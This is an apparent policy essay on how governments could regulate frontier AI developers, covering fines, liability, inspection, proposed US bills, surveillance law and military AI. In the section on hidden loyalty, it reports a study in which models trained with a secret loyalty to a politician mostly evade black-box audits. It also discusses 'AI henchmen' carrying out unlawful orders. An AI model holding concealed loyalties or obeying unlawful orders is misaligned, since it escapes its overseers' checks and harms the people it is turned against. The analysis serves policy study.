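A fine deters a breach only if it is larger than the gain divided by the chance of getting caught. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in 1968. If a company with a turnover of 40 billion has a 25% chance of getting caught, deterring a breach worth 1 billion takes a fine of more than 4 billion, or 10% of turnover. A fine of 3% would deter only breaches worth less than 300 million. If better inspection raised the chance of getting caught to 80%, the same fine would deter breaches worth up to 960 million.

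The deterrent could be weaker, because 3% is a maximum and the Act applies it to the previous year's turnover. A company whose turnover doubled in a year would pay at most 1.5% of its current turnover. The deterrent could also be stronger, because the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, which may cost far more than the fine.

American proposals have mostly used fixed sums. A draft law from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, set a penalty of 1 million dollars per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A company with a turnover of 40 billion dollars takes that in every 13 minutes. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would fine companies at least 1 million dollars a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). That minimum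 is less than 1% of the same company's daily revenue. The size of a per-violation penalty also depends on what counts as one violation. If a court counted each customer who used an untested model as a separate violation, a penalty of 1 million dollars for each would be ruinous.

### Liability, inspectors and chips

Each instrument depends on different information and leaves the company a different way out.

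| Instrument | What the government must find out | What the company stands to lose | How it might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | That a breach happened | Money, up to the cap | Pay, or leave a small market |
| Liability for harm | What caused the harm | Damages, up to what the company is worth | Bankruptcy |
| Approval before release | Whether each model is safe enough | Sales of that model | Use the model internally |
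| Evaluators inside the company | What to look for | Nothing, unless someone acts on their reports | Move work out of their sight |
| Control of chips and data centres | Who is using the chips | The means to train large models | Smuggle chips, rent them abroad or use fewer |
| Emergency orders | That serious danger is close | Use of the model, at once | Win in court |
| Nationalisation | How to run the company | Control of the whole business | Staff resign |

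Liability requires the least advance knowledge, because victims bring the evidence. But a company can't lose more than it has, which the economist Steven Shavell called the "judgment proof" problem. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $100 billion can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $1 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though no insurer could cover the whole $1 trillion.

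The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on one proposed framework, treats liability for severe harms as the part that would attach consequences to the framework's other duties. It criticises the framework for stating liability only as a principle. A judge would need to know, for example, whether a company is liable when a criminal removes its model's safeguards and then uses the model.

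When a model needs approval before release, the company has to come to the regulator, so the regulator doesn't have to go looking for offenders. But the regulator then needs enough staff to examine every model properly, or it will either approve models it doesn't understand or hold all of them back. In the United States this work would fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) puts CAISI's appropriation at $15 million and proposes $100 million a year, with permission to pay experts more than normal civil-service salaries.

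That increase could pay for a lot of inspection because there are few companies to inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading companies and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. If each company had 20 government evaluators, each costing $500,000 a year including computers, all five teams would cost $50 million a year. That is more than three times CAISI's current appropriation but half the proposed one.

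Private assessors have a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays them, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Government evaluators who work among a company's staff for years may also come to share the staff's outlook or hope for a job at the company. Moving the evaluators to a different company every year or two would reduce these risks, but they would lose some of what they had learned.

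Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising ideas and wanted a law so that no company could opt out. Much existing regulation requires less. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus among American states and other governments on requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks. These frameworks give a regulator commitments to hold a company to, but somebody still has to check whether the company keeps them.

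Chips are easier to monitor than ideas, much as armed groups in Congo found coltan easier to tax than gold. Chip controls can slow a rival country, but they are a poor way to keep a capability secret for long. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that export controls cannot stop the most advanced AI from spreading, and that domestic regulation deserves more of Washington's attention. They are right at least about models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, no order to the developer can recall the copies, so a rule has to apply before publication.

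### Four ways to block a model

None of three recent AI proposals in Congress has become law. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes how the FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to a bill in seven weeks, reaching the House on 23 July 2026. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. On 19 November, three House members, one of them a Republican, published the outline of a SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

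Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's report that month, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

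| Proposal | Who can stop a model | On what grounds | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | At once, for 45 days on a preliminary finding; then for 90 days at a time |
| MONITOR Act | The government, by withholding approval | The model has no approval | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Before release, or by emergency order |
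| Anthropic's bill | A court, at the government's request | The government proves imminent catastrophic risk | After the court rules |

All four could lead to the same result for a model that everyone agrees is dangerous. They differ most when the evidence is disputed, because they determine what happens in the meantime. Anthropic's bill lets the company keep selling the model until the government wins, so the company gains from delay. The MONITOR Act gives the government that advantage by barring sales until the government is satisfied.

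Under the FRONTIER Act, the government can issue an order first, and the company can appeal afterward. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The company can ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal district court in Washington. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's measures in March 2026, it got a temporary injunction in 17 days and a judgment in 171. A 90-day order would expire long before a judgment that took that long. The secretary could renew the order only by making a new finding, so the time limit may protect companies about as well as the appeal does.

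"Imminent catastrophic risk" is a hard standard to meet. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over 1 billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A model that helped criminals steal 10,000 dollars from each of half a million people would cause 5 billion dollars of damage, but arguably in half a million incidents. Imminence is even harder to prove when a company uses a model to design its successor, because it might be impossible to identify the day on which that use became an emergency.

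*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills in Congress. The Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies' own staff use them. CAISI could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or what goes into developing them, and could require a given level of human oversight. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because a company could argue for months about whether a model had become 20% or 40% more capable.

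The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave testing to independent organisations, and the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor and promises civil penalties, but the bill's sponsors are still collecting comments on the text. None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws.

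Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is delay. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after passage, which means July 2028 if Congress passed the act in January 2027. By comparison, the jump in hacking ability that AISI measured in 2026 took about seven months.

An emergency order also works only if the company can obey it. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bipartisan bill from July, would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. The bill followed a cyber incident involving two of OpenAI's models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

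### Soft nationalisation

A government can also gain control of a company without buying or seizing it. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, predict that the US government will tighten its control over AI companies one measure at a time as its security concerns grow. They think combining measures can address those concerns in nearly every scenario, and that the government would fully take over a company only as a last resort. They do not recommend this. Parliament took over the East India Company in much the same gradual way.

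The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes government control over AI companies growing in stages. First, the government monitors companies through reports, tests and lists of large computing clusters. Then it requires them to get permission for some training runs or releases. Finally, it takes part in their operations through secret projects, priority access to chips and a say in how they use their computers. The companies remain privately owned throughout, like many arms manufacturers.

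Much of the first stage has happened. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report on powerful models. A June 2026 executive order gave the government a way to examine new models up to 30 days before release, but made participation voluntary. The export-control directive issued that month was closer to the second stage.

The steps have not all gone in one direction. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025, declined to enforce his export control on model weights, and lifted the June directive after less than three weeks. Cheng and Katzke could call these pauses, but that would make their prediction hard to disprove. It would clearly fail if a crisis came and the government did nothing or seized a company outright.

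Complete nationalisation solves the problem of knowledge in theory, since the government would own the companies' records. In practice, the best researchers might leave. According to the Cairo Review, even China, which can compel its companies far more easily, has avoided takeovers partly for this reason. Some American politicians want to keep the option. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have officials consider nationalisation as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* describes this provision approvingly.

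### Power, knowledge or will

In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the law professor Simon Chesterman (2026) accepts that states can still control markets and chips and impose costs on companies, but argues that states' authority no longer matches where people make the important decisions. Executives at a few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. At a 2024 UN summit, states committed themselves to making their digital laws comply with human rights but only "called on" technology companies to respect them.

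Chesterman also thinks states hesitate to regulate AI. His earlier Just Security essay, *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, says most governments worry more about regulating too much than too little, because they fear driving innovation abroad. They also face a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but expensive to control once the harm is clear. In Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), the tragedy is that users have an interest in restraining AI companies but lack the leverage to do it, and the companies could restrain themselves but have no interest in doing so if it costs them profit.

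Schubert, like Cheng and Katzke, would say this underrates what a frightened government can do. In their view, states have the power and lack only the knowledge or the will to use it. The two sides agree on many of the facts but would recommend different remedies. Governments need people inside companies if the barrier is that decisions happen there, but existing laws may be enough if the barrier is will and an emergency changes ministers' minds.

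The events of June 2026 suggest that, once the US government decides to act, it mainly lacks knowledge. It needed no new law to restrict Anthropic's models. But public reports suggest it learned of the supposed flaw in one of them from Amazon, whose cloud service hosts Anthropic's models, and Anthropic disputed that the flaw justified such broad restrictions. If the government had had its own evaluators at Anthropic, it could have examined the supposed flaw itself.

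Political will matters more in ordinary times. Congress could have given CAISI ten times as much money in any recent budget, and the White House chose to make early access voluntary. That policy may be changing. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The companies' lobbying and the fear of falling behind China probably explain some of these choices, but the companies' power doesn't explain them completely.

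Chesterman also suggests that companies too big to regulate are too big, and says only China has successfully broken up technology companies, with Alibaba split into six. That example is weaker than it sounds, because Alibaba announced the split itself, kept the six units under one parent company and later dropped plans to separate some of them. Breaking up an AI company would reduce its political influence, but would do little to help a regulator see what happens inside and would create more companies to inspect.

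### Delays that nobody enforces

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while continuing smaller-scale research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. A pause by one company among several can do little more than that unless the others follow.

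Competing AI companies have little reason to delay voluntarily. Suppose two companies each earn 3 billion dollars if both delay and 2 billion if neither does. If only one delays, it earns 1 billion and its rival earns 4 billion. Each company earns 1 billion more by going ahead, whatever the other does, so both go ahead and earn 2 billion instead of 3 billion. Both would have reason to delay if the expected penalty for going ahead were more than 1 billion, so the 300 million in the EU fine example is too small.

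A company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it would have delayed anyway. For example, it might announce a six-week pause that a chip shortage would have forced on it. With an enforced delay, someone else decides when it ends, and the rule also covers rivals who disagree with it.

Companies could try to agree on a delay among themselves, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of an agreement. A signed promise to delay,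 with penalties for breaking it, would be much more likely to work but also much easier to attack in court. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

A law avoids most of this problem, because companies that obey the same statute haven't conspired with one another. American courts also generally protect competitors who lobby together for a law. Companies are therefore safer asking the government for a slowdown than arranging one themselves. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including some chief executives, made a similar request. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

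### Countries without an AI company

Most governments can't send an inspector to an AI company's headquarters or tax the profits it makes in its home country. They can threaten to close their market, but the threat is only as strong as the company's interest in staying. Suppose a company has $40 billion in annual revenue, gets 2% of it from one country, and makes a 25% profit there, or $200 million a year. If that country adopted the EU's cap on fines and imposed a fine of $1.2 billion, the company would do better to leave than to pay unless it expected more than six years of further profits there. If the EU imposed the same fine and provided 20% of the company's revenue, the company would earn $2 billion a year there and would probably pay.

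Small countries therefore gain a lot by adopting the same rule together. Ten countries like the one above would have as much weight as the EU in this example, if none of them departed from the rule to attract a data centre. Global agreement is further off. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that only seven countries, all rich, belonged to all seven of the main international AI initiatives, and that more than a hundred belonged to none.

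Governments can also regulate the organisations that use AI, such as hospitals and banks, which can't leave the country as a foreign AI company can. A health ministry could forbid hospitals to buy any model that hasn't passed a particular test, so developers would have to submit their models for testing or lose those customers. This works well for a model that gives bad medical advice, but it does nothing to stop a model from helping someone abroad attack the country's power grid, because the ministry can't regulate that user.

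Testing is the most affordable way to get more information. A government without its own AI company can still hire 30 good researchers to test models already on sale and publish what they find, or share the work with neighbouring countries. Testing a model before release requires the company's cooperation, which a small country can't compel.

A country can also run an openly published model on its own computers, where no foreign company or government can switch it off. The best of these models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading American ones. The Cairo Review predicts that more countries will choose them if Washington keeps intervening in American releases. Downloading a model protects a country against losing access to it, but gives the country no say in how the developer trained it or what the next version will do.

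## Limits on what governments may do with AI

The powers a government needs to stop a dangerous AI model would also help it take the model for itself. Evaluators inside a company could tell a security service which unreleased model is best at reading intercepted messages. An emergency order could switch a model off for the public and leave it running for the army. It therefore matters more who can restrain officials as their control over AI companies grows.

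### Gaps in surveillance law

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the US government compel American communications companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad. *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), a briefing from the privacy group EPIC, explains that the monitoring also captured Americans' messages "incidentally". The advocacy group ARI describes two ways around the usual warrant requirement. Officials could search the captured messages for a particular American, and they can buy records from data brokers.

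Until recently, the cost of mass surveillance protected most people from it better than the law did. Suppose 300 million people each send 50 messages a day. If an analyst can read 4,000 messages a day, reading them all would take 3.75 million analysts. If the average message has 20 words, an AI model that cost 10 cents per million words could read them all for about 30,000 dollars a day. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines such a system giving every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. In the post's view, this would be lawful if the government bought the data.

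The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bill before Congress, would close both gaps. According to the Office of Rep. Lofgren, it would require a warrant for Americans' data gathered under Section 702, except in emergencies, and ban the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers. Congress could not agree on a renewal, and the Section 702 authority expired on 12 June 2026. The expiry did not affect purchases from brokers, which never depended on Section 702.

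A law against surveillance also fails if nobody outside the agency knows what the agency is doing. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush's lawyers claimed that he could order the mass collection of phone and internet records without a warrant. Many Justice Department officials threatened to resign when they found out. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, the programme later moved under court supervision, and Congress ended it in 2015, about fourteen years after it began.

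### Weapons without soldiers

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department decides what is appropriate and can rewrite the directive.

A Senate committee voted in June to put the requirement into law, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports. Its draft of the annual defence bill would require each system to record how it selects targets and to allow people to supervise it and shut it off. The bill would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets. It would also direct the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

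In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) thought Congress's efforts still left important gaps. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still asking for strong rules in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the main constitutional reason for such rules in an interview quoted by Salon (2026), saying that the protections in the military depend on people who "would, we hope, disobey illegal orders". Human supervision preserves only part of that protection if one officer supervises 1,000 drones. A law meant to preserve people's ability to refuse illegal orders would also have to specify how many people must agree before the drones can fire.

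### Judges before and after the order

A court can review an order before officials carry it out, as when a judge issues a search warrant, or afterwards, when someone sues. Advance review can prevent harm, but the judge usually hears only the government's side.

On 17 March 2026, the special court that reviews Section 702 surveillance found major compliance problems. According to a senator's speech in the Congressional Record (2026), the press reported that the administration was appealing rather than fixing them. The government is entitled to appeal, and judges disagree about this law. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that an appeals court in 2019 and a district judge in 2024 supported the view that searches for Americans' data need a warrant or a recognised exception, while the surveillance court rejected it. But an agency that keeps searching during an appeal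 can gain a good deal from the delay.

Review after the fact helps only people who know the government has harmed them. Anthropic learned of the Pentagon's measures at once and sued within ten days, but someone whose messages an AI model has read will probably never find out. Courts also show little interest in enforcing limits on the president's war powers, according to *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, which argues that a contract permitting any "lawful use" therefore allows a wide range of uses.

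AI could also leave a victim with nobody to sue. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical prison warden who forges a note telling the pharmacist to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's sight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil-rights law, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner can't sue it, because it is not a "person" under that law. The staff aren't liable because they acted in good faith, and a state with strong legal immunity can't be sued either. Congress could fix this by letting victims sue the government directly for what its AI systems do, which O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for the federal government.

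### More than one key

Another safeguard is to divide control so that no office can misuse a model alone. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to apply the constitutional ideas of separated powers and federalism to AI. For example, a law could require a judge's approval before the defence department searches Americans' data with a model, and require that the model's logs go to both a committee of Congress and the department's inspector general.

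Dividing control helps only if the offices are independent of one another. President Trump fired about seventeen inspectors general in January 2025. In September, a judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. A committee run by the president's own party may also prefer not to read the logs. Even so, dividing control means that more people have to ignore an abuse for it to continue, and elections can change who runs the committee.

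### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI systems replace officials who might refuse an unlawful order, one response is to make the systems refuse it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose *law-following AI*, agents that serve whoever is in charge but refuse unlawful orders and won't use unlawful methods to carry out lawful ones. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". A human official may obey the law out of fear of prison or a lawsuit, but an AI henchman has no such fear for itself, so it has reason to obey the law only when breaking it would get its boss into trouble.

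O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore test agents before the government uses them in sensitive jobs, and keep out those that fail. Courts could cancel decisions that came from an untested agent. Chipmakers could build chips that run only certified agents, and Congress could require the government to use those chips.

Models are probably good enough at law for this to be worth trying. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in law school exams in 2025. But exam questions supply the facts, while an agent on a military network may know only what its commander tells it. If the commander says that the people in a building are about to attack, the agent may have no way to check.

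It is also unclear whose reading of the law the agent should follow. It could predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind the government never reach a court. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and an agent that accepted every one of them would have run Bush's phone-records programme. If agents follow judges instead, a single judge might change how every government agent behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to three judges chosen at random from around the country.

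Some critics doubt that an AI system can have legal duties when it is not a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to a possible precedent in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality. Others worry about rigid enforcement, since legislators often write rules they don't expect anyone to apply every time.

Law-following AI seems most useful for refusing flagrantly illegal orders, such as shooting peaceful protesters. It would help less in a disputed election, when both sides have legal arguments. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion that military AI should stay out of a real constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers, which works only if the army still has enough of them. Law-following AI also can't fill gaps in the law, so it would analyse purchased data on every American for as long as Congress allows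 that.

### Looking for a hidden loyalty

A model might pass every legal test and still secretly favour one person. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small models a hidden loyalty to a politician. Auditors who tested the models from outside mostly missed it. They did better when they knew which politician the models favoured, but still usually failed to detect the loyalty. Checking the training data worked better.

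Auditors therefore need access to the training data, which customers normally don't get. A law could give access to an independent body, but the developer might hide some of the data, and a government that had asked for the loyalty would be very unlikely to send auditors to find it. It would be harder for the developer to hide data, or for the government to conceal the loyalty, if staff could report to a court or a legislature without losing their jobs.

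### One national project or several developers

Some people want to merge the leading Western efforts into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from a research group that studies advanced AI, covers the arguments for and against this.

Merging Western AI projects into one would end the race between Western companies and could improve security. But the single project might attract more determined thieves and prompt China to speed up. It would also have no Western rival with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct, including secret loyalties, and it would work more closely with one president. The law could limit what the project did, or let many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought points out that a government could undo such rules more easily than it could undo competition,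 because companies must compete to survive. It tentatively concludes that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

The risk of accidents is a reason to want fewer projects. If each of five developers had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23%. The gap between one project and five would be smaller if all five used similar methods and would fail for the same reasons, or if regulators made each one safer. People who fear accidents more than coups can reasonably reach the opposite conclusion to Forethought's.

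### How well companies check governments

Having several AI developers restrains a government only if some of them are willing to oppose it. A company can refuse a demand, sue, or tell the public, and Anthropic did all three in 2026. Its public refusal made the government's power to buy Americans' data a national issue. A clerk who refused the same order could have been fired without the public knowing.

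But nobody elected the company's managers, and they usually earn more by agreeing. A government can also go to a rival, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI said its contract ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that later changes in the law would not loosen those limits. After consulting a national-security lawyer, Astral Codex Ten thought the published wording allowed anything lawful and that a court would probably apply the law as it stood at the time. OpenAI also kept control of its safety software, which might block some lawful uses, but it had published too little for Astral Codex Ten to judge.

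Phone companies faced a similar choice after 2001. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that Qwest had refused to give its customers' call records to the National Security Agency because it doubted that the request was legal. AT&T cooperated with the agency, and the surveillance went ahead. In 2008 Congress gave immunity from lawsuits to companies that had helped, in the same act that created Section 702.

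Competition among AI suppliers makes a government's improper demand more likely to be exposed, but it also makes refusal less effective. Suppose each company has a 60% chance of refusing such a demand, independently of the others. The government then has a 60% chance of getting nothing if there is one supplier, but only an 8% chance if there are five. A company that refuses can warn people and cause delay, but it seldom stops a government that has another supplier.

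### Four positions

| Position | Who holds it, or something close to it | What has to be true about coercive power |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the state over firms | Pete Hegseth, Ben Thompson, Noah Smith | Companies can obstruct an elected government, and voters and courts can restrain that government |
| Keep firms independent as a counterweight | Forethought, Dean Ball | Companies can refuse and survive, and the government can't easily replace them |
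| Bind both by law | O'Keefe and colleagues, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | People who command force will obey a court when it costs them something |
| Share control internationally | Forethought, in separate work | One country's AI could let it coerce all the others, and that country would accept limits beforehand |

People who want a stronger state point out that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. They add that an army can't depend on a supplier whose values might change. Lawfare did not support Hegseth's methods but had some sympathy with his position, because the principles Anthropic trains into its general models include prohibitions on harming others that no army could accept. It added that Anthropic exempts special-purpose models from these principles. But companies have little power to obstruct the government today, since Anthropic can't switch off a model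 that the military has installed. The case for a stronger state also depends on elections staying free, and a government that can read everyone's messages could make them much less free.

Supporters of independent firms argue that courts and legislatures are slow, so someone must be able to refuse the government before they act. That was the case in February 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon certain uses of its AI a month before any ruling. The company survived, but the Pentagon still had a supplier. Firms' independence would limit the government more if several companies refused the same uses, though firms that agreed on this in advance might face an antitrust suit.

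The case for binding both the government and AI developers by law is that the same rules could stop a president from giving an unlawful order and a developer from building a hidden loyalty into a model, without requiring trust in either. Truman gave back the steel mills, and the Trump administration obeyed the injunction protecting Anthropic, but neither president would have lost office by complying. A leader who expects to go to prison after losing power has much more reason to ignore a judge, and would need fewer people to cooperate if AI did their work.

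National safeguards give little protection to people in other countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI progress became explosive, the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government. Forethought has therefore proposed an "Intelsat for AGI", a US-led international project that would share its benefits with countries outside it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. Intelsat, founded in 1964, set up the first global network of communications satellites. An American company initially held about 61% of it, so its partners could not outvote the United States.

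If the first country to build AGI could then coerce all the others, its partners would have no way to enforce the treaty. They would need some physical control from the beginning, perhaps by putting the data centres in several countries and dividing the keys that unlock the model. The United States would have to agree to this while it was ahead.
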